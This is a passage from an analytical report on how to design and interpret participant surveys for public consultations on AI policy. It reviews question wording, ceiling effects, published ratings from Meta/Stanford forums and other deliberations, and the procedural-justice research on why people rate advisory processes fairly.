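A high Cronbach's alpha means that answers to a set of questions are correlated, but the questions may still not measure what the evaluator intended. Four questions about how friendly and patient the moderator was could easily reach an alpha of 0.90, and an evaluator could label the result "perceived procedural fairness", even though a friendly moderator can run an unfair meeting.

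Some faults even raise alpha. Suppose participants in the four-item example differ in how readily they agree with any statement, and this habit adds the same amount to all four of a person's answers. If the habit has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to the person's real opinion, each item has a variance of 1.5 and each pair a covariance of 1. The total variance is 6 + 12 = 18, and alpha rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The scale is more reliable but less valid, because part of what it consistently measures is the habit of agreeing.

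### Wording and answer options

The habit of agreeing is a particular problem when participants respond to statements, as in the 2023 dialogues and much of the other research described here. Suppose that 20 out of 100 participants agree with whatever they read, and the other 80 are evenly split on whether a process was fair. Then 60 people will agree if the statement is "The process was fair", and 60 will also agree if it is "The process was unfair". Mixing positive and negative statements cancels some of this out, but negative statements cause the kind of confusion seen in *AI and Collective Decisions*. A simpler remedy is to ask "How fair or unfair was the process?" and offer answers from completely unfair to completely fair, so that participants have no statement to agree with.

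A double-barrelled question asks about two things but allows only one answer. The first of the three statements in the 2023 dialogues, "This experience was enjoyable or meaningful", is mildly double-barrelled. Because of the "or", someone who found the session dull but meaningful can truthfully agree. Readers of the results then can't tell whether participants who agreed found the session enjoyable or meaningful, which a sponsor would presumably want to know.

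The statement about contributions is worse because it joins two claims with "and". Participants rated whether their contributions "will find their way to the appropriate place in the final output" and whether the organisers would use them appropriately to create a policy reflecting informed public consensus. A participant who expects the organisers to file her comment correctly but doubts that the policy will reflect any consensus has to decide which claim to rate.

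Answer options need as much care as questions. DemocracyNext's version of the OECD questionnaire mostly uses scales from 0 to 10. Where 0 means "not at all", participants can report that they had no influence. On some scales, though, the best answer is in the middle. Members rate the information they received from 0 ("too narrow") to 10 ("too broad"), with 5 meaning "just right". If half the members answer 0 and half answer 10, the average is still 5, so the evaluator has to report how the answers were spread.

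DemocracyNext strongly recommends keeping the exact wording, partly so that evaluators can compare results between assemblies. Evaluators should still read it closely first. In one question, members judge whether the length of the process was appropriate, and one of the options is "No, I think the amount of time was just right". That option contradicts itself, and members cannot answer that the process was too short, even though the next question is for people who wanted more time. A trial run with half a dozen people would probably reveal these problems.

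### Who asks, and when

Participants judge an event partly by the people who run it. In the 2023 dialogues, the host's closing explanation described a process to create policy that "reflects the informed consensus of the public". Participants then rated the statement "I would trust this process to create a policy which reflects informed public consensus". The statement nearly repeated the host's words, so agreeing with it amounted to believing the host.

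Attitudes to AI affect ratings in a similar way. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who used AI more or viewed it more favourably were more satisfied with all three processes. So were people who scored high on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I am always courteous even to people who are disagreeable". A consultation can therefore get higher ratings simply by attracting people who like AI and want to make a good impression, although their satisfaction may be real, since courteous people may also enjoy discussions more.

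People have more reason to please the organisers when the organisers can see who gave which answer. The OECD advises evaluators to let members answer confidentially so that they will be honest, and DemocracyNext adds that members should be able to skip any question. Evaluators can't offer full anonymity if they want to contact the same people after the sponsor's decision, but an outside evaluator can hold the names and give the sponsor only combined results. Combined results can still identify people if the groups are small. In a discussion group of eight with one woman over 70, a breakdown by group, age and sex would show the sponsor her answers.

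The OECD considers independent evaluation the most reliable but accepts that smaller processes may have to rely on participants' and organisers' own reports. If the organiser of a small consultation can't pay for an outside evaluator, someone other than the moderator can at least send out the survey and collect the answers.

Paying participants may make their ratings more favourable. The 2023 dialogues paid $12 to $15 an hour, and *AI and Collective Decisions* paid $10. Both recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and *AI and Collective Decisions* accepted only people with an approval rating above 95 per cent. Such people have good reason to stay on friendly terms with researchers, and may not know whether a harsh rating would count against them. Neither study varied the payment, so neither shows how much it affects ratings. But unpaid consultations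 would mostly attract people with spare time and strong views. It is better to pay everyone, and to tell them before the survey that their payment is settled and does not depend on their answers.

Organisers can also choose when to ask each question. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they liked a process during the discussion, straight after it, and once they had been through all three processes. Asking during a discussion can catch problems that people later forget, but it interrupts the discussion. If the group's result is available on the day, it makes sense to ask about the discussion before announcing the result, and about the result afterwards. Otherwise, participants who have just lost a vote may rate the moderator lower because of it.

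### A model questionnaire

The questions below are for a one-day consultation in which participants vote on a rule for a company's chatbot. Participants answer two questions in their own words and the rest on a scale from 0 to 10 with labelled ends. Every question also has an "I can't tell" option.

| When | Question | 0 and 10 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with the way the organisers ran the day? | Completely dissatisfied; completely satisfied | Satisfaction with the experience |
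| Before the result | How much chance did you have to say what you wanted to say? | None; as much as I wanted | Voice |
| Before the result | How fair or unfair was the way the group reached its decision? | Completely unfair; completely fair | Perceived procedural fairness |
| Before the result | How able do you feel to take part in decisions about how chatbots behave? | Not at all able; completely able | Internal efficacy |
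| After the result | How close is the result to what you wanted? | Not at all close; exactly what I wanted | Outcome favourability |
| After the result | How much, if at all, did you affect the group's result? | Not at all; a great deal | Perceived influence on the result |
| After the result | What will the company do with this result, as you understand it? | Own words | Whether participants know that the result is advisory |
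| After the result | How likely is the company to change the chatbot because of this result? | Certain not to; certain to | Expected influence on the sponsor |
| After the result | If the company adopted this result, how acceptable or unacceptable would that be to you? | Completely unacceptable; completely acceptable | Perceived legitimacy of the decision, and losers' consent among those who wanted another result |
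| After the result | How much do AI companies care what people like you think? | Not at all; a great deal | External efficacy |
| After the result | Which people who are not here today might this rule harm? | Own words | Possible faults in the rule |

Each construct has one question, which keeps the survey to a few minutes. With several hundred participants, random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in the average, but an error that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction does not. An evaluator with 20 participants would do better to write three questions on the construct that matters most and drop some of the other constructs. To compare the results with those of citizens' assemblies, the evaluator can use the OECD's questions on being heard and on feeling pressure to agree, which also run from 0 to 10. Organisers who never show participants the group's result should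 leave out the questions that depend on it.

The sponsor should see the answers separately. Ines, whose group voted to allow the chatbot romance she opposed, might give 9 for the day, 9 for fairness and 9 for her ability to take part. She might give 1 for how close the result was to her view, 5 for her effect on it because she persuaded two people, 1 for the chance that the company will change anything, and 2 for how much such companies care. The average, 5.1, would make her look as if she had no strong feelings.

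## Scores reported by consultations on AI

Most organisers publish only one or two headline ratings, not answers as detailed as the ones Ines gave. To interpret these ratings, readers need to know who answered, how the organisers recruited them, what the question was and whether the sponsor had promised to act. Results from before 2025 are best treated as a historical record, since about 40 per cent of the people at Meta's 2023 forum had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

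### Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025

Chang and colleagues report that the small-group discussions at the October 2023 forum scored above 8 on average in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, on a scale where 10 meant extremely valuable. Brazilians gave the highest ratings. The averages appear only on charts that start at 5, so readers have to estimate the figures.

YouGov recruited these participants from its panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Of the people invited, 39 per cent took part, ranging from 32 per cent in Brazil to 44 per cent in Spain. Nearly all participants filled in the final survey (1,541 questionnaires for 1,545 participants), but the ratings leave out everyone who turned down the invitation. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education to match each country's population. Weighting can't correct for the fact that everyone who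 rated the forum had been willing to spend a weekend on it. Meta says it also helps participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare when they need it.

In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, said that the high ratings "affirm the forum's success in making complex discussions accessible and relevant". The forum's quiz is a partial test of whether the discussions were accessible. Before and after the event, participants answered five factual questions about chatbots, all of which the briefing materials covered. Even after the event, fewer than half the participants answered correctly in 16 of the 20 results, which cover five questions in each of four countries. Only 24 per cent of American participants and 21 per cent of Spanish participants knew what kind of data developers use to train large language models,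 the systems behind chatbots.

The share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40 per cent before the event to 60 per cent after it, and the share of Americans rose from 34 to 50 per cent. Brazilians rated the event highest but learned least. Averaged over the five questions, their share of correct answers rose by about 4 percentage points to 34 per cent, while the Germans' share rose by about 11 points to 48 per cent. Four countries are too few to show that ratings and learning are unrelated, and people in different countries may use rating scales differently.

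The quiz is also a narrow test. Someone can form a sensible opinion on whether a chatbot should play a romantic partner without knowing how developers trained it, and one question required participants to select every correct answer from a list. The low scores show that participants can value a forum highly without absorbing much of its briefing, but they don't prove that the discussions failed.

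Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL writes that the 887 participants "rated the forum highly" and felt it had exposed them to other perspectives, but gives no figures. Chang and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 1,033 people, who had no event to rate and so could not provide the baseline that Coglianese wanted for satisfaction.

The most recent rating comes from a forum that Meta and Stanford held in November 2025 on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Meta reports 550 participants in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has published the ratings given by the 319 Americans, 87 per cent of whom rated the event valuable overall.

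Before the event, 38 per cent of these participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 50 per cent of the Americans at the 2023 forum, and more than half spent no time using AI tools for work or school. Afterwards, 47 per cent had a positive view. A fairly sceptical group can evidently value a discussion of AI, but the ratings would need to be broken down by attitude to show whether the sceptics valued it as much as the others.

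The questions about the software that moderated the discussions were more informative. More than 90 per cent agreed that it had given everyone the opportunity to participate, but 20 per cent, or roughly 64 people, also agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". They may have felt steered by its nudges to speak or by the arguments it presented on each proposal. Some of them may have agreed with every statement, but that habit would also have inflated the 90 per cent. To its credit, the lab that helped to build the software asked about influence and published the answer.

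Participants in the 2025 forum also took a quiz. The share who could describe frontier AI correctly rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who could define hallucinations rose from 38 to 55 per cent. But the share who knew what kind of data large language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. Participants also became more willing to take a position. On the proposal that users should control when the glasses record, the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 10 to 2 per cent. Not knowing what data the models use matters little for a rule about wearing the glasses in a classroom, but it would matter more for a rule about which recordings a company may use to train its models.

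All of these forums were advisory.

### Three rounds of dialogue in 2023

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* gives separate ratings for people who joined at different stages of a consultation. The organisers ran the consultation three times to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. In the first round of each run, participants learned about the subject and gave their views. The organisers used GPT-4, an AI model, to help draft guidelines from those views, then revised the draft with experts. In the second round, participants commented on the revised draft. In the third, a larger group voted on the final version. Across the three subjects, the organisers recruited 850 people for the first round, 850 for the second and 3,000 for the third, and about 90 per cent completed their session. All were Americans on Prolific.

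At the end, participants rated the three statements discussed in the previous section. The share who agreed that the experience was "enjoyable or meaningful" was 85 per cent in the first round, 87 in the second and 89 in the third. Over the same rounds, 69, 76 and 82 per cent trusted the process to create a policy reflecting informed public consensus, and 78, 77 and 82 per cent believed the organisers would use their contributions appropriately.

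The overall figures are 87 per cent for enjoyment or meaning, 75 per cent for trust and 79 per cent for appropriate use. They are close to the plain averages of the three rounds, although the third round had more than three times as many participants as either of the others. If each participant counted equally, trust would be about 79 per cent, assuming people completed the three rounds at similar rates. The overall figures therefore describe a typical session better than a typical participant, who was probably in the third round.

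The organisers recruited each round separately, so the rise in trust from 69 to 82 per cent doesn't show that anyone came to trust the process more. First-round participants rated the process before it had produced a policy, whereas third-round participants had just read the finished guidelines, which 75 to 81 per cent of them supported. People who like a policy have a reason to trust the process that produced it, so outcome favourability may explain part of the 82 per cent. The organisers could test this by comparing the trust ratings of supporters and opponents.

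The meaning of the statement about appropriate use also changed from round to round. In the first round, participants contributed opinions that might or might not shape a clause. In the third, they mostly voted, so to agree with the statement they only had to believe that the organisers would count their votes.

No AI company had committed to adopting the guidelines, and the organisers' closing message to participants named none that would follow them. The organisers developed the process in three months as part of OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI, and they describe it as a proof of concept. The 79 per cent who expected their input to be used appropriately were therefore predicting that it would help to write a document. That was a reasonable expectation, but it is not evidence of whether any chatbot would change.

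Participants were also more positive about AI than the general public. About 31 per cent were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10 per cent in a national Pew Research Center survey, and about 26 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 per cent in the survey. Of the more excited participants, 87 per cent supported the guidelines on medical advice, compared with 54 per cent of the more concerned. The organisers estimated that support among the whole public could be up to 10 points lower than they had measured. They made no such estimate for the participant ratings, which may be too high for the same reason.

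### The moral graph study

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a different method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. The questions were deliberately divisive, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about an abortion. An AI interviewer helped participants put into words the values they thought the chatbot should follow. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network that links each value to the ones people judged wiser.

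"What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?" reports that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. The second figure covers the whole sample, including people whose values did well, so it does not measure losers' consent. That would require the share among participants whose values ranked low, which could be much smaller. Suppose 400 of the 500 participants were content with where their values ended up, and 95 per cent of them called the graph fair. The overall figure would still be 89 per cent if only 65 per cent of the other 100 agreed.

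The study tested a method, so "fair" here means a fair picture of what participants valued. A participant could agree that the picture was fair and still object to a company training a chatbot on the graph.

### Liverpool's assembly in 2025

The Liverpool Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation met for four full days in March 2025. According to *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025), the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies by lottery, wrote to 21,000 households in the region. It selected at random from those who replied, balancing the group by demographic characteristics and attitudes to AI. The organisers still found fewer people with no knowledge of AI, or with serious concerns about it, than they might have expected.

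Participants wrote a charter with 11 principles for the use of data and AI in the region. Organisations likely to sign it, including the National Health Service and the regional authority, gave presentations on the first day, so participants met some of the people who would have to act on it. But nobody can enforce the charter. No single organisation owns it, and the signatories have to hold themselves and one another to account.

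The evaluators surveyed participants four times: after an introductory call, after the second and fourth days, and after an optional debriefing where participants could comment on a refined version of the principles. They also observed the project and interviewed participants during and after the assembly. In their summary, they describe the residents and organisations involved as "very positive about the experience", without giving scores. Participants felt that very little could be improved.

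The same evaluation also reports plenty of criticism. On the first day, participants went round four stations to learn about local AI projects, but tables and chairs blocked the way, and some people struggled to hear or didn't know where to go. Some worried that the organisers had steered them by showing them principles from other charters. The evaluators compared the final text with those principles and concluded that the examples had not unduly influenced it. Many people also doubted whether organisations would keep to the principles and wondered who would check. The *GM Nation?* survey similarly found that people approved of an event but doubted its effect.

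The evaluators were independent, but they shared their findings during the project, and the organisers followed their advice to mix up the table groups on the third day. This probably improved the assembly, but it also meant the evaluators were partly judging their own suggestion.

### The results side by side

| Consultation | Who gave the ratings | What they rated | Result | Power of the process |
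|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, from YouGov panels | How valuable the small-group discussions were, 0 to 10 | Above 8 in every country | Advice to Meta |
| Dialogues on AI assistants, 2023, first round | About 850 Americans from Prolific, paid $12–15 an hour | Enjoyable or meaningful; trust in the process; appropriate use of input | 85%; 69%; 78% | Proof of concept |
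| The same, second round | About 850, recruited and paid the same way | The same | 87%; 76%; 77% | Proof of concept |
| The same, third round | About 3,000, recruited and paid the same way | The same | 89%; 82%; 82% | Proof of concept |
| Moral graph study, published 2024 | 500 Americans, a representative sample | Felt well represented; thought the graph fair | 89.1%; 89% | Trial of a method |
| Meta forum on AI agents, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | The forum | "Rated highly"; no figure in Stanford's summary | Advice to Meta |
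| Liverpool assembly, March 2025 | Residents chosen by lottery from replies to a mailing | The experience | "Very positive", in the evaluators' words | Voluntary charter |
| Meta forum on wearables, November 2025 | 319 Americans | Whether the event as a whole was valuable | 87% | Advice to Meta |

### Scores with little room to rise

Almost every overall verdict in the table is favourable, and most of the numbers are close to the top of their scales. This suggests a ceiling effect, in which ratings are so high that evaluators can't use them to distinguish a good process from a better one. The next section discusses why people rate consultations so highly.

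Suppose 100 participants rate a forum from 0 to 10. Thirty give it 10, twenty-five give it 9, twenty-five give it 8, ten give it 7 and ten give it 5, for an average of 8.45. The organisers then improve the briefing and the moderation so much that every participant would add 2 points if the scale allowed it. The people who gave 10 can't go higher, and those who gave 9 can add only 1 point. The average rises to 9.6, so the survey records little more than half of the improvement. A second improvement of the same size would raise the average by only 0.3, to 9.9.

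The three rounds of the 2023 dialogues set participants very different tasks, but the share who found the rounds enjoyable or meaningful stayed between 85 and 89 per cent. Trust in the process varied by 13 points across the same rounds, a difference that questions about enjoyment alone would not have shown.

An average above 8 does not prove a ceiling effect, because if nearly everyone gave 8, participants could still rate a later forum higher. Organisers can show whether there is one by publishing how many people chose each point on the scale, especially the top one. They can also add questions on which scores have more room to rise. In the 2025 forum, asking whether the software had tried to influence the group revealed a possible problem that the 87 per cent figure alone would have hidden.

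### Why the scores can't be ranked

In the 2023 dialogues, 87 per cent of paid Prolific participants agreed that typing responses to prompts had been enjoyable or meaningful. In the 2025 forum, 87 per cent of American participants found a series of video discussions and expert panels valuable. The figures match by coincidence, since whether people enjoyed an event and whether they found it valuable are different questions.

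The American results from Stanford's 2023 and 2025 forums can't show whether the forums got better or worse, even though the same lab designed both. The researchers published averages for 2023, but for 2025 they published the share of participants who rated the event as valuable. An average can't be converted into a share without the underlying answers. Suppose an organiser counts any rating above 5 as "valuable". If 87 people out of 100 give a forum 6 and the other 13 give it 4, the share is 87 per cent and the average is 5.7. If the 87 people give it 10 instead, the share is still 87 per cent, but the average is 9.2.

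The participants also differed between consultations. Chang and colleagues recruited each country's sample separately and advise readers to treat the 2023 forum as four independent deliberations, so even Brazil's lead within that event is hard to interpret. Liverpool residents spent four days on a charter that would apply where they lived, while people in the third round of the dialogues gave their ratings after one online session. The moral graph study's 89 per cent is higher than the 82 per cent for trust in the last round of the dialogues, but the first figure is about a fair summary of values and the second is about whether a process would produce a policy that reflects consensus, which is harder to believe.

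Comparisons make sense only between answers from the same people in the same consultation. If 90 per cent of participants say that everyone could speak and 20 per cent say that the software tried to sway them, the two figures are comparable because the same people answered both questions at the same time, after the same event. The contrast gives the organisers a reason to look at how the software presents arguments. A comparison with another consultation would not give them anything so specific to act on.

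Any ranking would also leave out consultations reported without ratings, such as OpenAI's 2025 project on the Model Spec. Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab both summarised what the 503 participants in the November 2025 forum on AI agents wanted from the agents, but neither summary includes participant ratings. A missing score doesn't mean that participants were unhappy, since the organisers may not have asked for ratings or may have thought them less interesting than the findings. But organisers with poor ratings have the least reason to publicise them, so the published scores probably make consultations on AI look more popular with participants than they are.

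## Why people rate a process highly when it decides nothing

Selective publication may inflate the published scores, but it doesn't explain why participants rate advisory forums so highly. Since the 1970s, psychologists studying courts, workplaces and laboratories have found that people who lose a case or dislike a decision often still call the procedure fair if they had a chance to speak. Evaluators need to know how far this voice effect depends on real influence, because participants in an advisory forum can speak for a whole weekend without deciding anything.

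### Control over the argument and control over the decision

The research began with Thibaut and Walker, who published their main results in 1975. Colquitt based two of his fairness questions on their work. They distinguished two kinds of control that people in a dispute may have. People have decision control if they can determine the result, and process control if they can determine which evidence and arguments come up. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both. If they go to a mediator, they give up some process control but can still refuse a settlement. In a trial where each side presents its case to a judge, they keep process control but give up decision control. If an official investigates the dispute alone and then rules on it, the neighbours have neither.

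Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and ways of settling them. They left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students wouldn't just choose the system they knew. A strong majority thought the fairest procedure was one in which advocates for each side argued before a third party, who then decided. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the three decades of research that followed, reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation, while people in Asian countries tended to be divided between this procedure and mediation.

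Thibaut and Walker argued that people who can't make the decision themselves want to control what the decision-maker hears, because that gives them the best chance of a good result. An advisory forum on chatbots gives participants some process control, because they can raise arguments, but no decision control over the company. If Thibaut and Walker were right, participants should value the forum only as far as they expect their arguments to influence the company's decisions.

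A New Jersey experiment in the 1980s suggested that people want more than this. The state sent smaller car-accident claims to arbitration, an informal hearing with a verdict that did not bind the parties. Officials expected this to reduce the courts' workload, but MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, found that cases took longer to finish. Few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, because lawyers usually settled them privately. Once litigants could have a hearing, the share settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent. Plaintiffs and defendants both rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

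People may overstate how little they care about money, but these litigants acted on what they said by choosing the hearing. However, they could reject the arbitrator's verdict and ask for a trial. This is an important difference from forum participants, who can't take the question to anyone else if they dislike what a chatbot company decides.

### Speaking after the decision

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested directly whether voice needs to have any influence. In an experiment published in 1990, they gave 179 students a work task and had an experimenter set the workload. They assigned the students at random to one of three conditions:

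- Students with no voice had no chance to say what a reasonable workload would be.
- Students with voice before the decision heard a demanding workload described as tentative. The experimenter asked for their views and then announced a workload closer to what they wanted.
- Students with voice after the decision heard that the workload was final and would not change. The experimenter invited their comments anyway, listened, and repeated the original decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

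The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke after it gave lower ratings, but still rated the procedure significantly fairer than the students who had not spoken. The experimenter had told the students who spoke after the decision that nothing they said would count, so influence over the workload cannot explain why they rated the procedure fairer than those who had not spoken.

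The gap between the two groups who spoke is harder to interpret. Students who spoke before the decision also saw the experimenter make a concession, which may have affected their ratings as well as the timing. The comparison between students who spoke after the decision and those who did not speak is more useful for advisory forums, and the experimenter made no concession to either group.

Speaking after the decision also increased students' sense of control, although they had none. The students may have valued being heard for its own sake, or they may have suspected that their comments could still make a difference, despite what the experimenter had said. Later researchers found that people who speak after a decision often do think they can still affect it. The experiment therefore shows that voice can raise fairness ratings without having any influence, but not that people value voice they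 firmly believe to be useless. Under either explanation, an evaluator cannot safely infer influence from a fairness rating.

### Three explanations

The control explanation fits the 1990 experiment only if people are wrong about how much control they have. Lind and Tom Tyler, another psychologist, proposed a different explanation, the group-value model. They argue that people depend on groups for things they couldn't get alone, but risk neglect or exploitation when they let others decide. People therefore look to procedures for signs of their standing in the group, such as whether the decision-maker is neutral and trustworthy and treats them with respect. A moderator who waits for a shy participant to finish shows that the participant matters, whether or not the argument affects the decision.

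Several studies support this model's prediction that procedures matter most to people who care about belonging to the group. In studies MacCoun reviews, fair treatment affected people more when they identified strongly with the group, when they scored high on a need to belong, and when the authority came from their own group. In a survey of union members of various ethnicities, fair procedures generally made people more willing to accept a supervisor's decisions, except for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

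It is less obvious which group a participant in a chatbot forum belongs to. Few people think of themselves as members of Meta. Participants may care more about the seven or so people in their discussion, or about whether a university treats them as competent citizens. If so, they could rate a forum highly for respect for reasons that have little to do with the company that paid for it.

A third explanation is that voice makes people expect to win. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, note that nobody had tested this directly by varying whether people could speak and then asking what result they expected. In their first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to think of uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The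 others were told that this step was being skipped, and wrote about their home towns instead.

Only half the students in a session could win, so letting everyone argue their case couldn't raise everyone's chances. The students who had argued were still clearly more confident of winning. They also rated the process as fairer, with an average of 6.88 on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 6.48 for the others. But confidence didn't explain the higher fairness ratings. If it had, more confident students should have rated the process as fairer, but the correlation between the two was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. According to the paper's abstract, expectations account for "only part" of the effect, but neither of its experiments found evidence that they account for any of it.

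The second experiment, with 355 people, added a third condition and a question about whether participants felt valued. Some people could argue their case, some learned that they wouldn't get the usual chance to do so, and some heard nothing about such a chance. As in the first experiment, those who could speak expected to do better. Feeling valued helped to explain why they rated the process as fairer than people who were refused a say did, which fits the group-value model. It did not explain the difference in fairness ratings between those who could speak and those who had heard nothing about a chance to speak.

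This evidence for the group-value model is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't vary how valued people felt. Participants rated fairness and feeling valued on the same questionnaire, and some of the statements were similar. Anyone who liked the experimenter had a reason to rate both highly. The finding on expectations is stronger, because the researchers assigned voice at random and expectations rose both times.

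Converted to the 0-to-10 scale that the Stanford forums use, the average fairness ratings in the second experiment were about 8.0 among people who had a say, 7.5 among those who never heard that they might have one, and 7.3 among those who were refused one. Participants had no reason to think badly of the experimenter, and they rated the process well even when they had just lost the chance to defend their work. Having a say accounted for less than 1 point of the rating in this experiment, so an evaluator who credits an 8 entirely to a well-run discussion could be overstating the discussion's effect.

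### When voice matters less, or backfires

Lind and Kees van den Bos later suggested that people use fairness as a shortcut when they are uncertain. People who have to hand a decision to others want to know whether those others can be trusted. A fair procedure and a fair result are each some evidence of this, so people who lack one kind of evidence rely on the other kind. In a series of laboratory experiments, voice usually still had some effect, but it made less difference when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what others had received, or learned the result before they learned about the procedure.

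Participants in most consultations on AI have hardly any of this information, because they fill in the survey before the sponsor decides. They do know about the procedure they have just been through. On Lind and van den Bos's account, having a say should affect people's judgements most in these conditions. The effect may be smaller when the sponsor is a firm as well known as Meta, because many participants will already have decided whether they trust it.

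Voice can also make things worse, because people who speak and are then ignored may be angrier than if nobody had asked. Researchers call this the frustration effect, after work by the psychologist Robert Folger in the 1970s. Whether it happens depends partly on the decision-maker. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people could speak either before or after a leader's decision. Those who spoke afterwards felt worse and were more willing to withdraw than those who spoke beforehand, but only when the leader was highly confident rather than hesitant.

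One possible reason is that a confident leader seems able to act on advice, so people notice when the leader doesn't. An AI company that announces a firm plan and then holds a forum about it may therefore provoke more resentment than a company that sounds unsure. This gives a company that has already decided an incentive to sound undecided, because honestly saying what it has settled may lower its ratings.

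Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that people's sense of justice also depended partly on how others judged the result. A participant may be content with an advisory forum until another participant tells them that the company did the opposite of what their group recommended, but by then the organisers have usually closed the survey.

Strong moral convictions can also limit the effect. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that a fair trial improved people's opinion of a verdict when the case was ambiguous. When people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair even if the trial was fair. Participants who believe that a chatbot should never flirt with a lonely user may react the same way if the company allows it. Participants with no firm view on how blunt a chatbot should be are more likely to judge the decision by how the company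 reached it.

The effect of voice also varies by culture. MacCoun reports that it is stronger where people are less willing to accept aloof behaviour from the powerful, as in the United States and Germany compared with China and Mexico. A sponsor that holds the same forum in several countries may therefore gain more from listening in some than in others.

### How the process and the result affect each other

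Participants care about results, but how much they care depends on the procedure. In 1996, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies and found that the fairness of a procedure generally had a larger effect on people's opinion of an authority or organisation when the result was bad for them. The result also had a larger effect when the procedure was unfair.

Invented scores out of 10 illustrate this. Suppose people who got what they wanted give a company 9 after a fair procedure and 8 after an unfair one. People who didn't get what they wanted give it 8 after a fair procedure and 3 after an unfair one. Not getting what they wanted lowers people's rating by only 1 point if the procedure was fair, but by 5 if it was unfair. A sponsor about to make an unpopular decision therefore gains the most from a well-run consultation. If a company expects most participants to dislike its norm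 on advertising in chatbots, holding a respectful forum about it would be worthwhile for the company even if nobody there read the report.

The pattern reverses when people judge themselves. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, explain both patterns by whom people hold responsible. Someone who fails to get a promotion after an unfair procedure can blame the manager. If the procedure was fair, blaming the manager is harder, so the person thinks less badly of the manager but sees the failure more as their own.

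In one of the team's studies, 276 American police officers recalled a recent encounter with a colleague, rated how fair the colleague had been and how well it had turned out for them, and completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire. Officers who reported better outcomes had higher self-esteem, but only when they thought the colleague had acted fairly. The effect was small, with fairness, outcomes and the combination of the two accounting for 3 per cent of the differences in self-esteem. The officers also chose which encounter to recall, and those with high self-esteem may remember encounters differently. The researchers ran three further studies, partly to test their explanation under controlled conditions.

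The theory predicts that Ines, who lost a vote she considered fair, will be somewhat forgiving of the organisers and a little harder on herself, perhaps concluding that her argument was poor. A fair consultation could therefore raise participants' opinion of the sponsor while lowering some people's belief in their own ability to take part, and averaging the two answers would hide both changes.

The table applies these patterns to an invented forum on whether a chatbot may remember what users told it in earlier conversations.

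| Pattern | When to expect it | In the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Voice raises fairness ratings, even without influence | People don't know the result or how far to trust the decision-maker | Participants rate the day before the company has responded |
| Voice makes less difference | People know the result first, already have a firm view of the decision-maker, or hold a strong moral conviction | A participant who regards any stored conversation as spying judges the company by its decision |
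| Voice lowers ratings | People see a confident decision-maker ignore them, or hear from others that the result is unfair | The company launches the memory feature a week later, exactly as it had planned |
| A fair procedure softens a bad result | People are judging the organisation or its decision | Participants who lost the vote still think well of the organisers |
| A fair procedure sharpens a bad result | People are judging themselves | The same participants feel less able to argue about technology |

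### MacCoun's warning and the best reply

If people accept bad results more readily after a fair procedure, and can find a procedure fair without having influenced it, the powerful can easily win acceptance by giving people respect and a hearing while keeping the decision. This is the "double-edged sword" in the subtitle of MacCoun's review. He connects it with false consciousness, the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing their own situation clearly, but he uses the term warily because it implies that scholars understand ordinary people's lives better than those people do.

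One of MacCoun's examples comes from a study of personal injury cases. A collaborator watched lawyers agree a settlement with a judge while their clients were absent. The plaintiff's lawyer doubted that his client would accept it, because she was hoping for a hearing. So the judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and let her give her account as a witness would. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims staff more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

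Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw the same danger in their own results. They found that students who gave their views after being told the decision was final still considered the procedure fairer than students who had no chance to speak. They thought this effect would be even more likely when a decision-maker hides that people's input makes no difference, and they suspected that such concealment is more common in real life than the openness in their experiment.

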